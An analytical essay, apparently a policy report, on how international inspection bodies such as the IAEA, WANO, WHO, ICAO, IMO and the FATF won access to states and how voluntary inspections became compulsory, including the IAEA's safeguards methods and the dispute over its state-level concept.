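Only the operator and WANO's regional centres receive the report. According to Kovynev, this is because employees talk more freely, and give better information, when they trust the reviewers to keep it private. This is plausible, since reviewers learn much of what they know from people who could easily have kept quiet. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from estimating how often reviewers miss a serious problem.

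WANO made its reviews more demanding after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. It now aims to review each plant every four years and follow up after two, according to WANO's *Peer review*. It also reviews company headquarters, because decisions there affect safety at the plants. According to an interview in EPRI Journal, WANO also began giving the chief executive a confidential numerical assessment after each plant review. Some in the industry had complained that WANO's regions applied its programmes inconsistently, so the London office began overseeing them.

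More recently, WANO has begun collecting about 60 performance indicators every quarter from its members' 400 or more reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. WANO chose the indicators partly by analysing more than 1,000 past reviews for early signs of trouble, such as a growing maintenance backlog. The indicators make WANO less dependent on what a plant shows reviewers during a two-week visit, though the plants still supply the figures.

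WANO's reviews leave out plant design, which mattered greatly at Fukushima. A tsunami overtopped the plant's defences and flooded its backup power supplies, which was largely a failure of design. One of the twelve projects that WANO began after the accident concerned the fundamentals of design safety. But according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), WANO uses high-level design information only as background, and neither evaluates a plant's design nor recommends changes to it. Members have agreed to let their colleagues judge how they run their reactors, but rebuilding a reactor on their colleagues' advice would cost far more than changing how it is run.

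### The IAEA's safety missions

The IAEA also reviews reactor safety, but its safety teams have none of the rights of its safeguards inspectors and can visit a power station only if the government asks.

The IAEA created its Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) in 1982. The first went to the Kori plant in South Korea in August 1983, and by the programme's fortieth anniversary the agency had carried out 218 missions to 37 countries. Since only about 30 countries run nuclear power plants today, very few can have refused the missions altogether. But the agency has reported a rate of six to eight missions a year, which is too few to reach each plant often.

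NucNet's *IAEA head calls on nuclear plants to ask for Osart missions* reports that demand for the missions grew after Fukushima and that Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, called on every member state with nuclear plants to host one within three years. He could not require this because governments have kept responsibility for nuclear safety, unlike nuclear material, for themselves.

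The OSART team sorts its findings into recommendations, suggestions and good practices. The plant and the national regulator can comment before the agency completes the report, according to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?*. The agency lifts its restrictions on the report after 90 days unless the host country asks it not to. A government can therefore keep a bad report from the public, but it may have to explain its request.

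Some findings become public sooner. In November 2026, at the end of a mission to the Shin-Kori 2 reactor in Busan, the IAEA announced that the plant should consider strengthening its industrial safety and doing more to prevent the spread of radioactive contamination. Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA urges safety upgrades at Shin-Kori 2 nuclear reactor in Busan* reports that the managers already had a draft and could correct factual errors in it. The IAEA also praised their professionalism and listed several good practices, which makes this kind of publicity tolerable for a host.

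Follow-up visits have been a standard part of the programme since 1989. Three to five experts return after about 18 months to see what the plant has done. In an analysis of 35 such visits between 2012 and 2018, the IAEA found that operators had resolved over 95% of the findings or were making satisfactory progress on them.

The figure is impressive but should be read with care, because it combines completed work with work in progress and comes from the agency's assessment of its own programme. It covers only plants that invited the team back, which operators generally do but are not required to do. The findings also concern operations, so many of them call for better procedures or training, which a plant can usually provide within 18 months. The figure is good evidence that hosts take the missions seriously, but not of how they would respond to a demand to close a reactor. The missions also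 do not try to rate a plant's overall safety.

### Scoring countries' readiness for epidemics

WHO's joint external evaluations began in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa showed how badly prepared many countries were. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, require governments to be able to detect and respond to outbreaks and to report on that capacity each year. Before the evaluations began, governments assessed their own capacity. The evaluations add outside experts, but a country has to volunteer for one.

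The government first scores itself with WHO's questionnaire, whose 2022 edition has 56 indicators in 19 areas, including laboratories, vaccination and border controls. Experts from other countries and international organisations then visit for about a week, discuss the evidence with officials and agree on final scores with them. Scores range from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). More than 100 countries had completed an evaluation before Covid-19 interrupted the programme in early 2020.

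States accept these visits even though WHO publishes the reports, including many with scores of 1 and 2. The host has some protection because it takes part in agreeing the scores. A poor country can also gain from a low score, because its health ministry can show the independent report to donors and to its own finance ministry.

This incentive could also distort the results. A government has reason to understate its capacity if it wants aid and to overstate it if it wants prestige, and the visitors have only about a week to detect either. High scores did not guarantee a good response either, because an evaluation records whether a country has laboratories and plans, but not whether its leaders will use them. The United States scored well in 2016 and later reported more Covid-19 deaths than any other country.

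### The search for the origin of Covid-19

In May 2020 WHO's member states asked its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, to help identify the source of the virus that causes COVID-19, including through field missions. Their resolution did not give WHO the right to enter China, so WHO had to negotiate terms with the Chinese government. Under those terms, Chinese scientists would carry out the first studies in Wuhan, and international experts would then review them. China also had to agree to the experts WHO chose.

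The visit was due to begin in early January 2021. Some of the team had already set out when Tedros said that China had not completed their entry permissions and that he was very disappointed. The team arrived on 14 January, spent two weeks in quarantine and left on 10 February. The joint team had 17 international and 17 Chinese members.

The team asked for the raw data on 174 people in Wuhan who had fallen ill in December 2019. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said the team received only a summary. Line-by-line records would have let the experts check who had been near which market and when, and look for earlier cases that the Chinese analysis might have missed. The team also could not get stored samples from Wuhan's blood donors tested for signs of earlier infections.

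The joint report, published in March 2021, rated it likely to very likely that the virus had reached people through an intermediate animal, and extremely unlikely that it had come from a laboratory. Tedros said on the day of publication that the team had reported difficulty getting raw data and that the laboratory hypothesis needed further investigation. The United States, Britain, Japan and eleven other countries complained of delays and missing data and samples.

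The Chinese members also had a say in the text. The leader of the international experts, Peter Ben Embarek, later told Danish television that his Chinese colleagues had accepted a mention of the laboratory hypothesis only if the report recommended no specific studies of it. Readers therefore cannot tell how far the words "extremely unlikely" reflect the evidence rather than a negotiation. The international experts' competence did not help here, because they never received the records they would have examined.

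China maintains that it cooperated fully. Its scientists said they had shown the visitors the important data and that Chinese privacy law barred them from handing over copies. In July 2021 China rejected WHO's plan for a second phase, which included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. A deputy health minister, Zeng Yixin, called the plan arrogant towards science, and the government argued that the search should move to other countries. In June 2025 WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported that the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals, but that it could not exclude any hypothesis. China had still not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information on animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information on the work and safety conditions at its laboratories.

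Governments have since revised the rules without giving WHO a right of entry. Under the International Health Regulations, WHO can ask a government to verify reports of an outbreak and can offer to help assess it on site. If the government declines, WHO may share what it knows with other states when the danger is great enough. The amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", but a government can still refuse entry to a WHO team. The pandemic agreement that member states adopted in May 2025 expressly denies WHO's secretariat any authority to direct national laws or policies.

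### Hosts that accepted damaging reports

Several cases do not fully fit the view that hosts invite only inspectors whose findings they can contain. If that view were right, seriously damaging reports should be rare, and hosts should reject those that appear.

Philadelphia Electric could not contain INPO's findings on Peach Bottom, and its executives lost their jobs over them. The company had joined INPO years before, when it could not know what inspectors would find. By 1988 its voluntary membership had come to work much like a mandate, because leaving would have put its insurance at risk and would not have removed the federal regulator.

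Countries that publish low preparedness scores accept embarrassment in return for a better chance of money and help. Japan accepted criticism for a different reason when it hosted an IAEA fact-finding mission in May 2011, two months after the Fukushima accident. The team reported that the tsunami hazard had been underestimated at several Japanese sites. People around the world had already seen the flooded plant, so Japan had more to gain from showing that it was willing to learn than to lose from the finding.

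Containment therefore seems to matter most when a report could assign blame for irreversible harm. A country whose laboratories score poorly gets a plan to improve them, and a reactor with weak maintenance gets a visit from someone who does it well. If investigators had found that the pandemic began in a Chinese laboratory, or in a market that officials had failed to control, China would have faced accusations and demands for compensation, and no offer of help could have made up for them.

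The cases have a selection bias that is hard to remove, because a host that expects a damaging report can decline to invite inspectors, and then there is no report to count. Peach Bottom is informative because its owner could not avoid inspection this way. INPO chose when to return and what to look at, and continued after the company would probably have preferred it to stop.

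## How voluntary inspections became compulsory

Nuclear safeguards, aviation audits, shipping audits and reviews of countries' controls on money laundering all began with a few states that could have refused inspection. All four now cover nearly every state. If an inspection body can gain a mandate through competence, these histories should show that governments admitted inspectors by choice, came to trust their work, and made inspections compulsory for that reason.

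### Nuclear safeguards

The IAEA began work in 1957 with the authority to apply safeguards but almost no staff to do so. In 1959 its safeguards staff consisted of five professionals and two secretaries, with no inspectors and no plants to inspect, according to a history the IAEA published in 1987. By the end of 1959, the United States had nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries. These agreements required safeguards, which American officials at first applied themselves.

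Fischer, who helped draft the agency's statute and ran its external relations until 1982, describes the resistance it met in *Nuclear Safeguards* (2007). In January 1959 the Board of Governors approved the first safeguards agreement, which covered one small Japanese reactor and its fuel. The fuel was three tonnes of natural uranium from Canada, according to IAEA Bulletin's *60年原子能机构核查活动* (2022). Several Board members vigorously opposed even this agreement. The Soviet Union called safeguards a "spider's web" that would trap developing countries and stifle their science. India distrusted international controls on its young nuclear industry. Some Western European governments wanted to protect Euratom, the European nuclear community, which had its own inspectors.

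Supporters of safeguards cited the long argument over one small reactor as proof that the IAEA needed a standard text. Its Board approved one, *INFCIRC/26*, in 1961, but it covered only reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat. It also gave host governments much control over the inspectors. The agency had to announce each routine inspection at least a week ahead, and the government chose the inspectors' airport and route and could send officials with them everywhere.

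The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. That year it also began inspecting four reactors in the United States, which had no duty to admit inspectors. *International Inspections in the U.S.* (Downing, 1968) reports that a ten-man team stayed at a private reprocessing plant in West Valley, New York, in August and September 1967, while the plant processed fuel from one of these reactors. The visit gave the agency practice at a type of plant that few countries had. It probably also helped American diplomats, who could tell other governments that a commercial plant had undergone an inspection without serious harm.

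In 1963 the Soviet Union unexpectedly announced its full support for safeguards. The agency had been inspecting for only about a year, so its record can hardly have persuaded the Soviet government. Fischer attributes the change to the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet quarrel with China and, above all, worry about West Germany's nuclear programme. The Board could then extend safeguards to reactors of every size, and by 1968 to almost every type of nuclear plant. Canada, Britain and the United States had the agency take over monitoring of the reactors they were supplying to India, Japan and other countries. India agreed only when it was clear it could not get American technology otherwise, so some of these early inspections were not entirely voluntary.

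The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in March 1970, extended inspections from individual plants to whole countries. West Germany and Japan, the countries whose neighbours worried most, refused to ratify until they had acceptable terms. They feared industrial espionage, and they resented that the treaty required no inspections of their American, British and French competitors. The system the Board approved in 1971 met many of their demands by keeping visits to a minimum and limiting routine access to agreed points in declared plants. Finland's agreement, in 1972, was the first under the treaty. Euratom's members without nuclear weapons ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976, after the agency had agreed to combine its inspections with their own.

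By then they had a strong practical reason to join. The NPT forbids its members to supply nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty unless the material is under IAEA safeguards. According to Fischer, this meant the United States could no longer legally supply fuel for reactors in Belgium, Italy and West Germany until those countries had ratified the treaty and accepted full safeguards.

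The concessions to West Germany and Japan had serious consequences. Iraq ran a large weapons programme that inspectors did not detect until 1991, because they monitored only the plants it had declared. But the obligation to accept inspections kept spreading. In 1980 China, France, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa were still outside the NPT. By 1995 India, Israel and Pakistan were the only countries with significant nuclear programmes that had joined neither the NPT nor a regional equivalent.

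### Aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards for pilots, aircraft and airlines. Each member state applies them through its own regulator and must tell ICAO where its rules differ. Few states reported these differences. *Aviation Safety and ICAO* (Huang, 2009) quotes Michael Milde, a former head of ICAO's legal bureau, who compared the standards to the emperor's new clothes, which everyone praised although the emperor was naked.

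The United States was the first to check foreign regulators. Its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) visited 12 countries whose airlines wanted to fly to the United States, and the results led it to set up a permanent programme in August 1992, according to FAA (2016). By September 1994 it had assessed more than 30 foreign regulators, with results that FAA (1994) called "mixed".

The FAA had no power over foreign governments, but it could influence whether their airlines received permits. *The Legitimacy of the International Civil Aviation Organization's Universal Safety Oversight Audit* (Detra, 2006) explains that American officials checked whether a regulator had laws that matched ICAO's standards and enough trained staff to enforce them. If the regulator failed, its airlines could not start flights to the United States, and those already flying there could not expand. From 1994 the FAA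 also published its ratings, so passengers could avoid airlines from countries that failed. By April 2006 it had published results for 99 regulators, 22 of which did not meet the standards.

Other governments generally accepted that countries should follow ICAO's standards, but many did not want the United States to police them. In June 1995 ICAO's Council approved voluntary assessments as an alternative, and these began in March 1996. Donors paid for the assessments, and only the assessed state saw the full report. ICAO's teams assessed 67 states within two years and found that weak oversight was a worldwide problem, according to ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*. In November 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities considered these results in Montreal and unanimously recommended regular, mandatory audits of every member.

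Some governments objected strongly. Senegal asked whether mandatory audits were compatible with state sovereignty. In February 1998 ten of the Council's 33 members, including Australia, Canada, India and Mexico, argued in a joint paper that the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty, gave the organization no executive role in making states comply. China did not want ICAO to look like the police, and France thought the plan would require a change to ICAO's charter.

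ICAO's Assembly approved the programme for all 185 members anyway in the autumn of 1998. Warwick, reporting from Montreal, described it as the organisation's first "enforcement" powers. As an odd compromise to address the objections, the resolution made the audits mandatory but provided that ICAO would carry them out "always with the consent of the State". Each government therefore signed a memorandum before its audit. ICAO states that nobody could modify the text, while Huang, who worked in its legal bureau, recalls that some governments requested amendments and that ICAO avoided substantial changes.

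Audits began in January 1999. A team reviewed a country's documents, visited its regulator and sent it an interim report. The government answered with a plan to correct the faults, and ICAO issued a final report that assessed the plan. In the first round ICAO audited 181 states and missed seven, including Afghanistan, Iraq and Somalia, mainly for security reasons. Huang found no record of any state refusing an audit. By ICAO's own measurements, the average share of oversight requirements that states had not put into effect fell from 32.6% in the initial audits to 17.5% by the time it had followed up in 162 states.

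ICAO widened access to the results gradually. From 1999 all members could read a summary of each audit, and after a decision in 2004 they could read the whole report. Sixty-six states agreed in March 2006 to let the public see their results, and by July 2008 every audited state had agreed.

Huang argues that the audits have become fully compulsory in law because states have accepted them for years, both in statements and in practice. This seems to go too far, since each state still signed a memorandum of consent and nobody has tested what would happen if one declined. ICAO's de facto authority to audit is nearly complete, but its de jure authority still depends partly on each host state's signature.

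### Shipping audits

Each ship sails under the flag of a country, which is responsible for its safety, and owners can choose a flag with lax supervision. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) writes the safety and pollution rules that these countries apply. Its founding convention gives it no power to monitor or enforce those rules, as IMO (2013) acknowledges.

In June 2002 nineteen member states proposed that IMO audit governments. That November the oil tanker Prestige sank off Spain, and within weeks the European Union's governments had declared their support for a compulsory scheme, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2005)586* (2005). IMO's Assembly nevertheless made the scheme voluntary. In its November 2003 resolution (IMO, 2003), the Assembly urged governments to volunteer and added that the organisation should fully respect their sovereignty.

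Smaller maritime countries had doubts about the audits. MarineLink reports on a seminar in Malmö at which many speakers said they had hesitated at first but now supported them. The speakers disagreed over whether the audits should become mandatory, though several expected outside pressure to make them mandatory in practice.

IMO finished the audit standard and procedures in 2005. It audited 67 member states between September 2006 and December 2015, according to IMO's *Historic background*. ICAO's voluntary assessments had covered the same number of states in two years. By September 2013, IMO's auditors had found something to improve in every state they had visited, and no government had refused to let IMO circulate the findings to other members. One audited country had made no arrangements to collect the data for up-to-date sea charts, because its law did not clearly give anyone the job.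 Elsewhere, several ministries shared a country's duties and nobody was in overall charge.

In late 2009 the Assembly decided to make audits compulsory. Lloyd's List's *IMO to make controversial audit scheme mandatory* called the move significant, although it would take several years. Denmark and other countries were still pressing for compulsory audits in 2012 and hoped they would start in 2015, according to Maritime Professional's *Ship Safety & Environment* (2012). The requirement took effect in January 2016.

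IMO gave its audits a firmer legal basis than ICAO did by writing them into its main treaties on safety, pollution, crew training and related subjects. Most of these treaties have a *tacit acceptance* procedure, under which an amendment binds the members unless enough of them object by a deadline. Huang estimates that getting enough ratifications for an ordinary amendment to the Chicago Convention would have taken at least 15 years, which helps explain why ICAO used memoranda instead.

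By July 2026, when the first compulsory round was complete, IMO had audited 168 member states, or 94% of the total (IMO, 2026). The second round begins in July 2027, and IMO plans to use data on each country to decide which states to audit first.

### Money laundering reviews

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no founding treaty. The leaders of seven large industrial democracies set it up at their Paris summit in 1989 to stop drug traffickers from moving money through banks. In 1990 it issued forty recommendations, including that banks should identify their customers and report suspicious payments. In the early 1990s its members began *mutual evaluations*, in which officials from several countries visit another member and judge how well it follows the recommendations.

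FATF members had completed two rounds of reviews by 1999, and the reviews had begun to have consequences. In February 2000 the FATF threatened to suspend Austria because it allowed anonymous savings accounts, and Austria abolished them.

In June 2000 the FATF published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories outside its membership, including the Bahamas, Israel, Panama and Russia, and asked banks to take special care with customers there. Most of those listed had never invited its evaluators. Several small states with offshore banks protested that rich countries were judging them by rules they had not helped to write, but most of them quickly changed their laws. The FATF listed 23 places in all and removed the last in 2006. Russia left the list in 2002 and became a member in 2003.

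The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank also disliked the list. They wanted voluntary evaluations that used the same method for every country. When they agreed in 2002 to take part in the evaluations, the FATF suspended new rounds of listing. It introduced its present lists after a request from the G20 governments in 2009. These lists draw on the regular evaluations and can include FATF members. The FATF placed Turkey under increased monitoring in 2021 and South Africa in 2023.

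More than 200 countries and territories now take part through the FATF or its regional partners. No treaty obliges them to, but a country on the list becomes a more expensive place to do business. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that listing reduces the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. A government would gain little by refusing evaluators, because it would also risk being listed for that.

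### The conditions compared

| | Nuclear safeguards | Aviation audits | Shipping audits | Money laundering reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary record before the change | Eight years, at individual plants | Under three years, 67 states | Nine years, 67 states | Two rounds, members only |
| Standard agreed beforehand | A first version in 1961, rewritten in 1971 | ICAO's safety standards | IMO's treaties, and an audit code from 2005 | Forty recommendations, written by members |
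| Cost of staying out | Loss of nuclear fuel and technology | Bad reputation, and possible limits on airlines | Bad reputation, and more suspicion in foreign ports | Costlier access to banks and investors |
| Reciprocity among powerful states | Weak, since five are exempt | Yes | Yes | Yes among members, but not for those listed in 2000 |
| Confidentiality | Details of plants stay secret | Reports private at first, public by 2008 | Findings go to other members | Summaries public at first, full reports later |
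| Triggering event | The NPT and fear of a West German bomb | US ratings, then the results of the voluntary assessments | The Prestige sinking helped start the scheme, but the duty came 13 years later | Decision of the members in 2000 to list outsiders |

In every case, inspectors had a written standard before they had general access. This helped most in aviation and shipping, where governments had accepted the rules long before and auditors checked only whether they were following them. A government could hardly object without suggesting that it might not be complying. The places that the FATF listed in 2000 had not agreed to follow its rules, so they protested more loudly. West Germany and Japan signed the NPT before the Board had written the detailed inspection rules, but did not ratify it until they had seen them.

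Staying out also had disadvantages in every case, though their severity varied widely. A country without reactor fuel loses electricity, while one that avoided a shipping audit might only have attracted suspicion. Jessen and Zhu point out that other systems already monitored flag states continuously. For example, port inspectors had been boarding foreign ships and detaining unsafe ones for decades, so shipowners using a flag with a poor reputation already faced delays.

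All four bodies kept at least some of their findings private at first. This probably made it easier to volunteer, but it cannot explain why the inspections became compulsory, because many voluntary schemes also keep their findings private.

A longer voluntary record did not guarantee a faster change. Of the three bodies that inspected willing hosts before making inspection a general duty, ICAO had the shortest record but made the change fastest. Nor did most members have to volunteer first, since about two-thirds of ICAO's members had not done so when the Assembly voted. Reciprocity among powerful states is not essential, because the NPT became nearly universal while exempting the five states whose weapons worried the others. The table shows no common type of trigger. Only the shipping scheme owed much to a disaster, and its members still took more than a decade to make it compulsory.

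### Did pressure do the work?

A sceptic could argue that in all four histories inspections became compulsory because powerful governments or markets made refusal too damaging, and that the inspectors' competence only made the result easier to tolerate. Fischer supports part of this argument when he writes that the effectiveness of safeguards has largely depended on American initiatives and support.

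The timing fits the sceptic's account well. The Soviet Union changed its mind in 1963 for strategic reasons, when the agency had hardly inspected anything. The FATF's 2000 list affected countries whose governments had little experience of its evaluators. In aviation, Huang describes ICAO's audits as the "lesser evil" for governments that faced American assessments, and quotes the FAA's statement that it sometimes uses "the threat of unilateral action to spur a multilateral initiative". The speed of change is also consistent with pressure. Aviation, where an airline could be shut out of the American market, went from the first formal assessments to compulsory audits in under seven years. Shipping, which had no single equivalent threat, took more than 13 years from the first proposal.

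But pressure from the United States does not fully explain the aviation case. The FAA had published assessments of 99 regulators by 2006, while ICAO had audited 181 states in its first round, so roughly 80 countries admitted ICAO's auditors without a published American assessment. Some may have hoped to open routes to the United States later, or feared the inspections of foreign aircraft that European airports had begun in 1996. Others may have agreed because the audit was cheap and the report was private. But if American pressure had been the only reason, at least a few of them would probably have refused.

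Pressure is also a poor explanation for why governments preferred one inspector to another. The United States was already inspecting nuclear plants in the 1950s and aviation regulators in the 1990s, with skilled staff and plenty of leverage. In both cases an international body took over much of the work and reached countries that would have resisted a permanent American inspectorate. Each body had to be competent enough for the United States to rely on its results. The IAEA could demonstrate its competence at the American reactors and the West Valley plant, and ICAO could do so through its 67 voluntary assessments.

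These early inspections probably contributed more by revealing the hosts' shortcomings than by creating trust. Before 1996 a government could believe that most others followed ICAO's standards, because few had reported otherwise. The voluntary assessments showed that many did not, and probably understated the problem, since a regulator in serious trouble would have been less likely to volunteer. The shipping audits had a similar effect, because they found faults in every country visited, including those confident enough to apply. Governments that supported compulsory audits could then cite this evidence that states needed to check one another.

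In this account, competent inspectors make pressure on states more tolerable, and their findings also create some of the demand for compulsory inspections. The only clear cases are aviation and, to a lesser extent, shipping. The sceptic's explanation is better for nuclear safeguards and money laundering, where competence mainly affected how the inspections worked and how far other governments and banks relied on them.

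None of the four histories fully follows the sequence from voluntary access to trust to duty. Aviation comes closest, but the American ratings came before the voluntary programme. The kind of duty also varies. The NPT and the amended shipping treaties created legal obligations, ICAO's audits combine a resolution with signed consent, and the FATF relies on the consequences of being listed.

### The test-ban treaty and other contrary cases

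Four cases are too few to separate the effects of six conditions. All four also succeeded, so a condition they share might be just as common among failures. The cases are not fully independent either, because many of the same governments belong to both ICAO and IMO, and those that designed the shipping audits could already see that the aviation audits had not led to disaster.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had most of the advantages in the table. Seismologists had cooperated for years before the negotiations, and the agreed inspection rules would apply to all member states, including nuclear-weapon states. But the treaty is not in force, so no state has a duty to admit inspectors under it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999.

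The missing condition is a penalty for staying out. The United States and China have not ratified the treaty, but they still receive data from its monitoring network and have not lost fuel supplies, flights or access to banks. They are also powerful enough to resist the kind of pressure that worked on small offshore banking centres. Governments that decline the IAEA's reactor safety missions face no comparable penalty either, and the missions remain voluntary after more than 40 years.

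The test-ban treaty also differs in that any one of the 44 states it names can keep it from entering into force. Reluctant countries had less power to block the four successful cases. The NPT needed ratification by Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and any 40 other states, so only those three could each have held it up alone. ICAO's Assembly decided by vote, most of IMO's amendments took effect unless enough members objected, and the FATF's members published their list without asking the countries on it.

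If the test-ban treaty had an easier rule for taking effect, it would have been in force long ago, since more than 170 states have ratified it. Those states could then have requested inspections of one another. But a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so the American and Chinese test sites would still be closed to inspectors.

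## How expertise widens a mandate, and who objects

Once inspectors have a right of entry, their results can become the best argument for expanding it. When they find something the existing rules do not cover, they explain what further powers they would need, and governments decide whether to grant them. This happened with the IAEA after 1991 and with the OPCW during the Syrian civil war.

Separating three kinds of claim helps explain the quarrels that followed. *Measurement* shows what is in a sample, such as enriched uranium in a pinch of dust. *Inference* reconstructs how it got there. *Attribution* names who did it. Governments generally contest measurement less than inference, and inference less than attribution.

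### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The discovery of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme in 1991 showed the limits of checking only declared material. Iraq had tried to enrich uranium with giant electromagnets, a technique the United States had abandoned soon after the Second World War because it used so much electricity. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre where IAEA inspectors regularly visited other buildings. They could account for the nuclear material in those buildings without learning anything about the ones next door.

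### What a swipe reveals

To take an environmental sample, an inspector wipes a surface with a clean cotton cloth about 10 cm square and seals it in plastic bags. Plants that process uranium shed microscopic particles, which settle on ledges, ducts and door frames and are very hard to remove completely.

A laboratory can dissolve the whole cloth and measure the average composition of the uranium on it, or pick out single particles and analyse each in a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight. A uranium oxide particle a thousandth of a millimetre across contains around ten billion uranium atoms, enough to measure its share of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment increases.

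Particle analysis takes longer but can reveal much more. Suppose a cloth picks up 999 particles of natural uranium, which is 0.71% uranium-235, and one particle of the same size enriched to 60%. The average is 0.77%, which looks almost natural, but that one particle would show that somebody had made or handled uranium close to weapons grade.

Neither method shows how a particle reached the surface. In 2003 inspectors found highly enriched uranium particles at Iranian centrifuge sites, although Iran had declared no such enrichment. Iran accepted the measurement but said the particles had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad. The agency obtained centrifuge parts from Pakistan for comparison, and in 2005 it reported that the results tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the particles.

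### Programme 93+2

In 1993 the IAEA's Secretariat, its permanent staff, began a reform programme that it called 93+2 because it planned to deliver proposals within two years, in time for the 1995 conference on the future of the NPT. The Secretariat argued that safeguards agreements covering "all" nuclear material already obliged it to check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. The Board of Governors endorsed this reading. But a duty to look for undeclared material did not open any new doors, so the Secretariat divided its proposals into those it could carry out under existing agreements and those that needed new consent:

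| | Within existing agreements | Needing new consent |
|---|---|---|
| Swipe samples | At places inspectors could already enter | Elsewhere in the country |
| Information | Details of closed plants and old operating records | Mining, research without nuclear material, and the manufacture of sensitive equipment |
| Visits | Unannounced routine inspections at strategic points | Other buildings on nuclear sites, and undeclared locations |

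The agency began routine swipe sampling in 1996. Inspectors already had the right to take samples at strategic points, so the technique let them learn more from a visit without any new right of access. This is the simplest way for expertise to widen a mandate, because it requires no new agreement from governments.

The measures that needed governments' consent became the Additional Protocol, which requires wider declarations and allows short-notice visits. Governments kept control of the most ambitious use of sampling, *wide-area* sampling, which would search a whole region's air, water or soil for traces of a hidden plant. The protocol mentions it, but the agency may not request it until the Board has approved the method.

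According to the IAEA, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force in June 2025, and 138 of them also had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that Guinea and Somalia brought protocols into force in 2026, which should make the total 146. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that another 47 states had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol at the end of 2024.

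According to Hiroshima for Peace, Brazil objects to treating the protocol as the normal standard because states join it voluntarily. The draft final document of the 2022 NPT conference took a middle position. It described joining as a sovereign decision that creates a legal obligation once the protocol is in force, and encouraged the remaining states to join. More than 25 years after the Board approved the model text, most governments had accepted the protocol because of better techniques and a well-known failure, but joining was still voluntary for the rest.

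### From counting material to judging states

The protocol gave the agency much more information, and its staff changed how they used it. They now evaluate the state as a whole, roughly once a year, instead of assessing each plant separately. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three sources for this work: what the state reports, what inspectors collect in the field, and everything else, including news, scientific articles and information that governments volunteer about one another. An internal database automatically collects new items from open sources twice a day, and an analyst responsible for a group of countries confirms or discards each one.

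The analysts use all this to work out *acquisition paths*, the technically plausible routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon. The anthropologist Anna Weichselbraun, who did fieldwork in the section that trains inspectors, told Ballesteros (2020) that the agency settled on plausible paths because a search for all possible ones would never end. Even the plausible paths were too many for a country with a large nuclear industry. Following the agency's guide, analysts therefore also estimate how long each path would take, so that inspectors can concentrate on the fastest. The weakness of this approach, Weichselbraun points out, is that some states seeking weapons chose methods the agency had dismissed as outmoded or inefficient. Iraq's use of electromagnets is an example.

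In a summary of her dissertation for CaMP Anthropology, Weichselbraun describes the change as a shift from quantitative, administrative knowledge to qualitative knowledge. She argues that it undermined the source of the agency's authority. Governments had trusted inspectors because they appeared to apply fixed rules to numbers, with little room for opinion. An analyst who judges whether a research programme makes sense for a civilian industry is giving an opinion. According to Weichselbraun, member states have viewed the analysts' work with "deep suspicion". In the interview she says one of the main reasons for the controversy is that this work resembles that of national intelligence services.

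For a state with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, the evaluation can lead to a *broader conclusion* that all the nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. According to the EU's statement, 75 states have this conclusion and evaluations are still under way for 63 more. A broader conclusion is an inference about something absent. Weichselbraun reports that most inspectors would agree they are never completely certain, and they were more comfortable with this uncertainty than the diplomats were.

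Outsiders cannot check these judgements the way they can check a chemical laboratory, because nobody can give the analysts 100 countries to assess and then reveal which had secret programmes. Even if all 75 conclusions were correct, that record would still be compatible with an error rate of about 4%, by the reasoning that applies to laboratory tests.

### Russia's quarrel with the state-level concept

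The Secretariat called its method the *state-level concept*, and from 2012 Russia led the opposition to it at the agency's meetings. Argentina, Brazil and other countries shared some of Russia's concerns. Russia complained that the Secretariat had introduced the concept without the Board's approval. It also warned that plans tailored to each state would replace equal treatment with subjective judgements, which powerful governments could influence. Its most serious objection was to the use of information from third parties, especially intelligence. Russia argued that the agency should rely on states' declarations and its own inspectors' findings, and that any accusation from elsewhere should be open to examination.

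The Secretariat replied in reports to the Board in 2013 and 2014 that the concept gave the agency no new rights and placed no new obligations on states. It said the plans would depend on objective factors, such as a country's nuclear facilities, the skill of its accounting authority and the agency's experience there, not on politics. It also promised to assess the reliability of third-party information and to give states a chance to explain inconsistencies before it drew conclusions.

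This answers the legal objection well, since existing agreements oblige the agency to look for undeclared material, and it can hardly do that from declarations alone. It is less convincing on subjectivity, because two analysts could weigh the same list of objective factors differently. Relying on intelligence is also risky, as the agency knew from the forged letters about Iraqi uranium purchases that it had exposed in 2003. That episode supports both sides, because a government passed on false evidence and the agency's staff caught it.

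Russia, as a nuclear-weapon state exempt from comprehensive safeguards, had little need to protect its own plants, so the dispute was more about who would influence judgements on other countries. Weichselbraun argues that the new methods are biased in a different way, because they direct attention to suspected cheats and make the position of the recognised nuclear powers seem natural. This criticism applies to Russia as much as to the United States.

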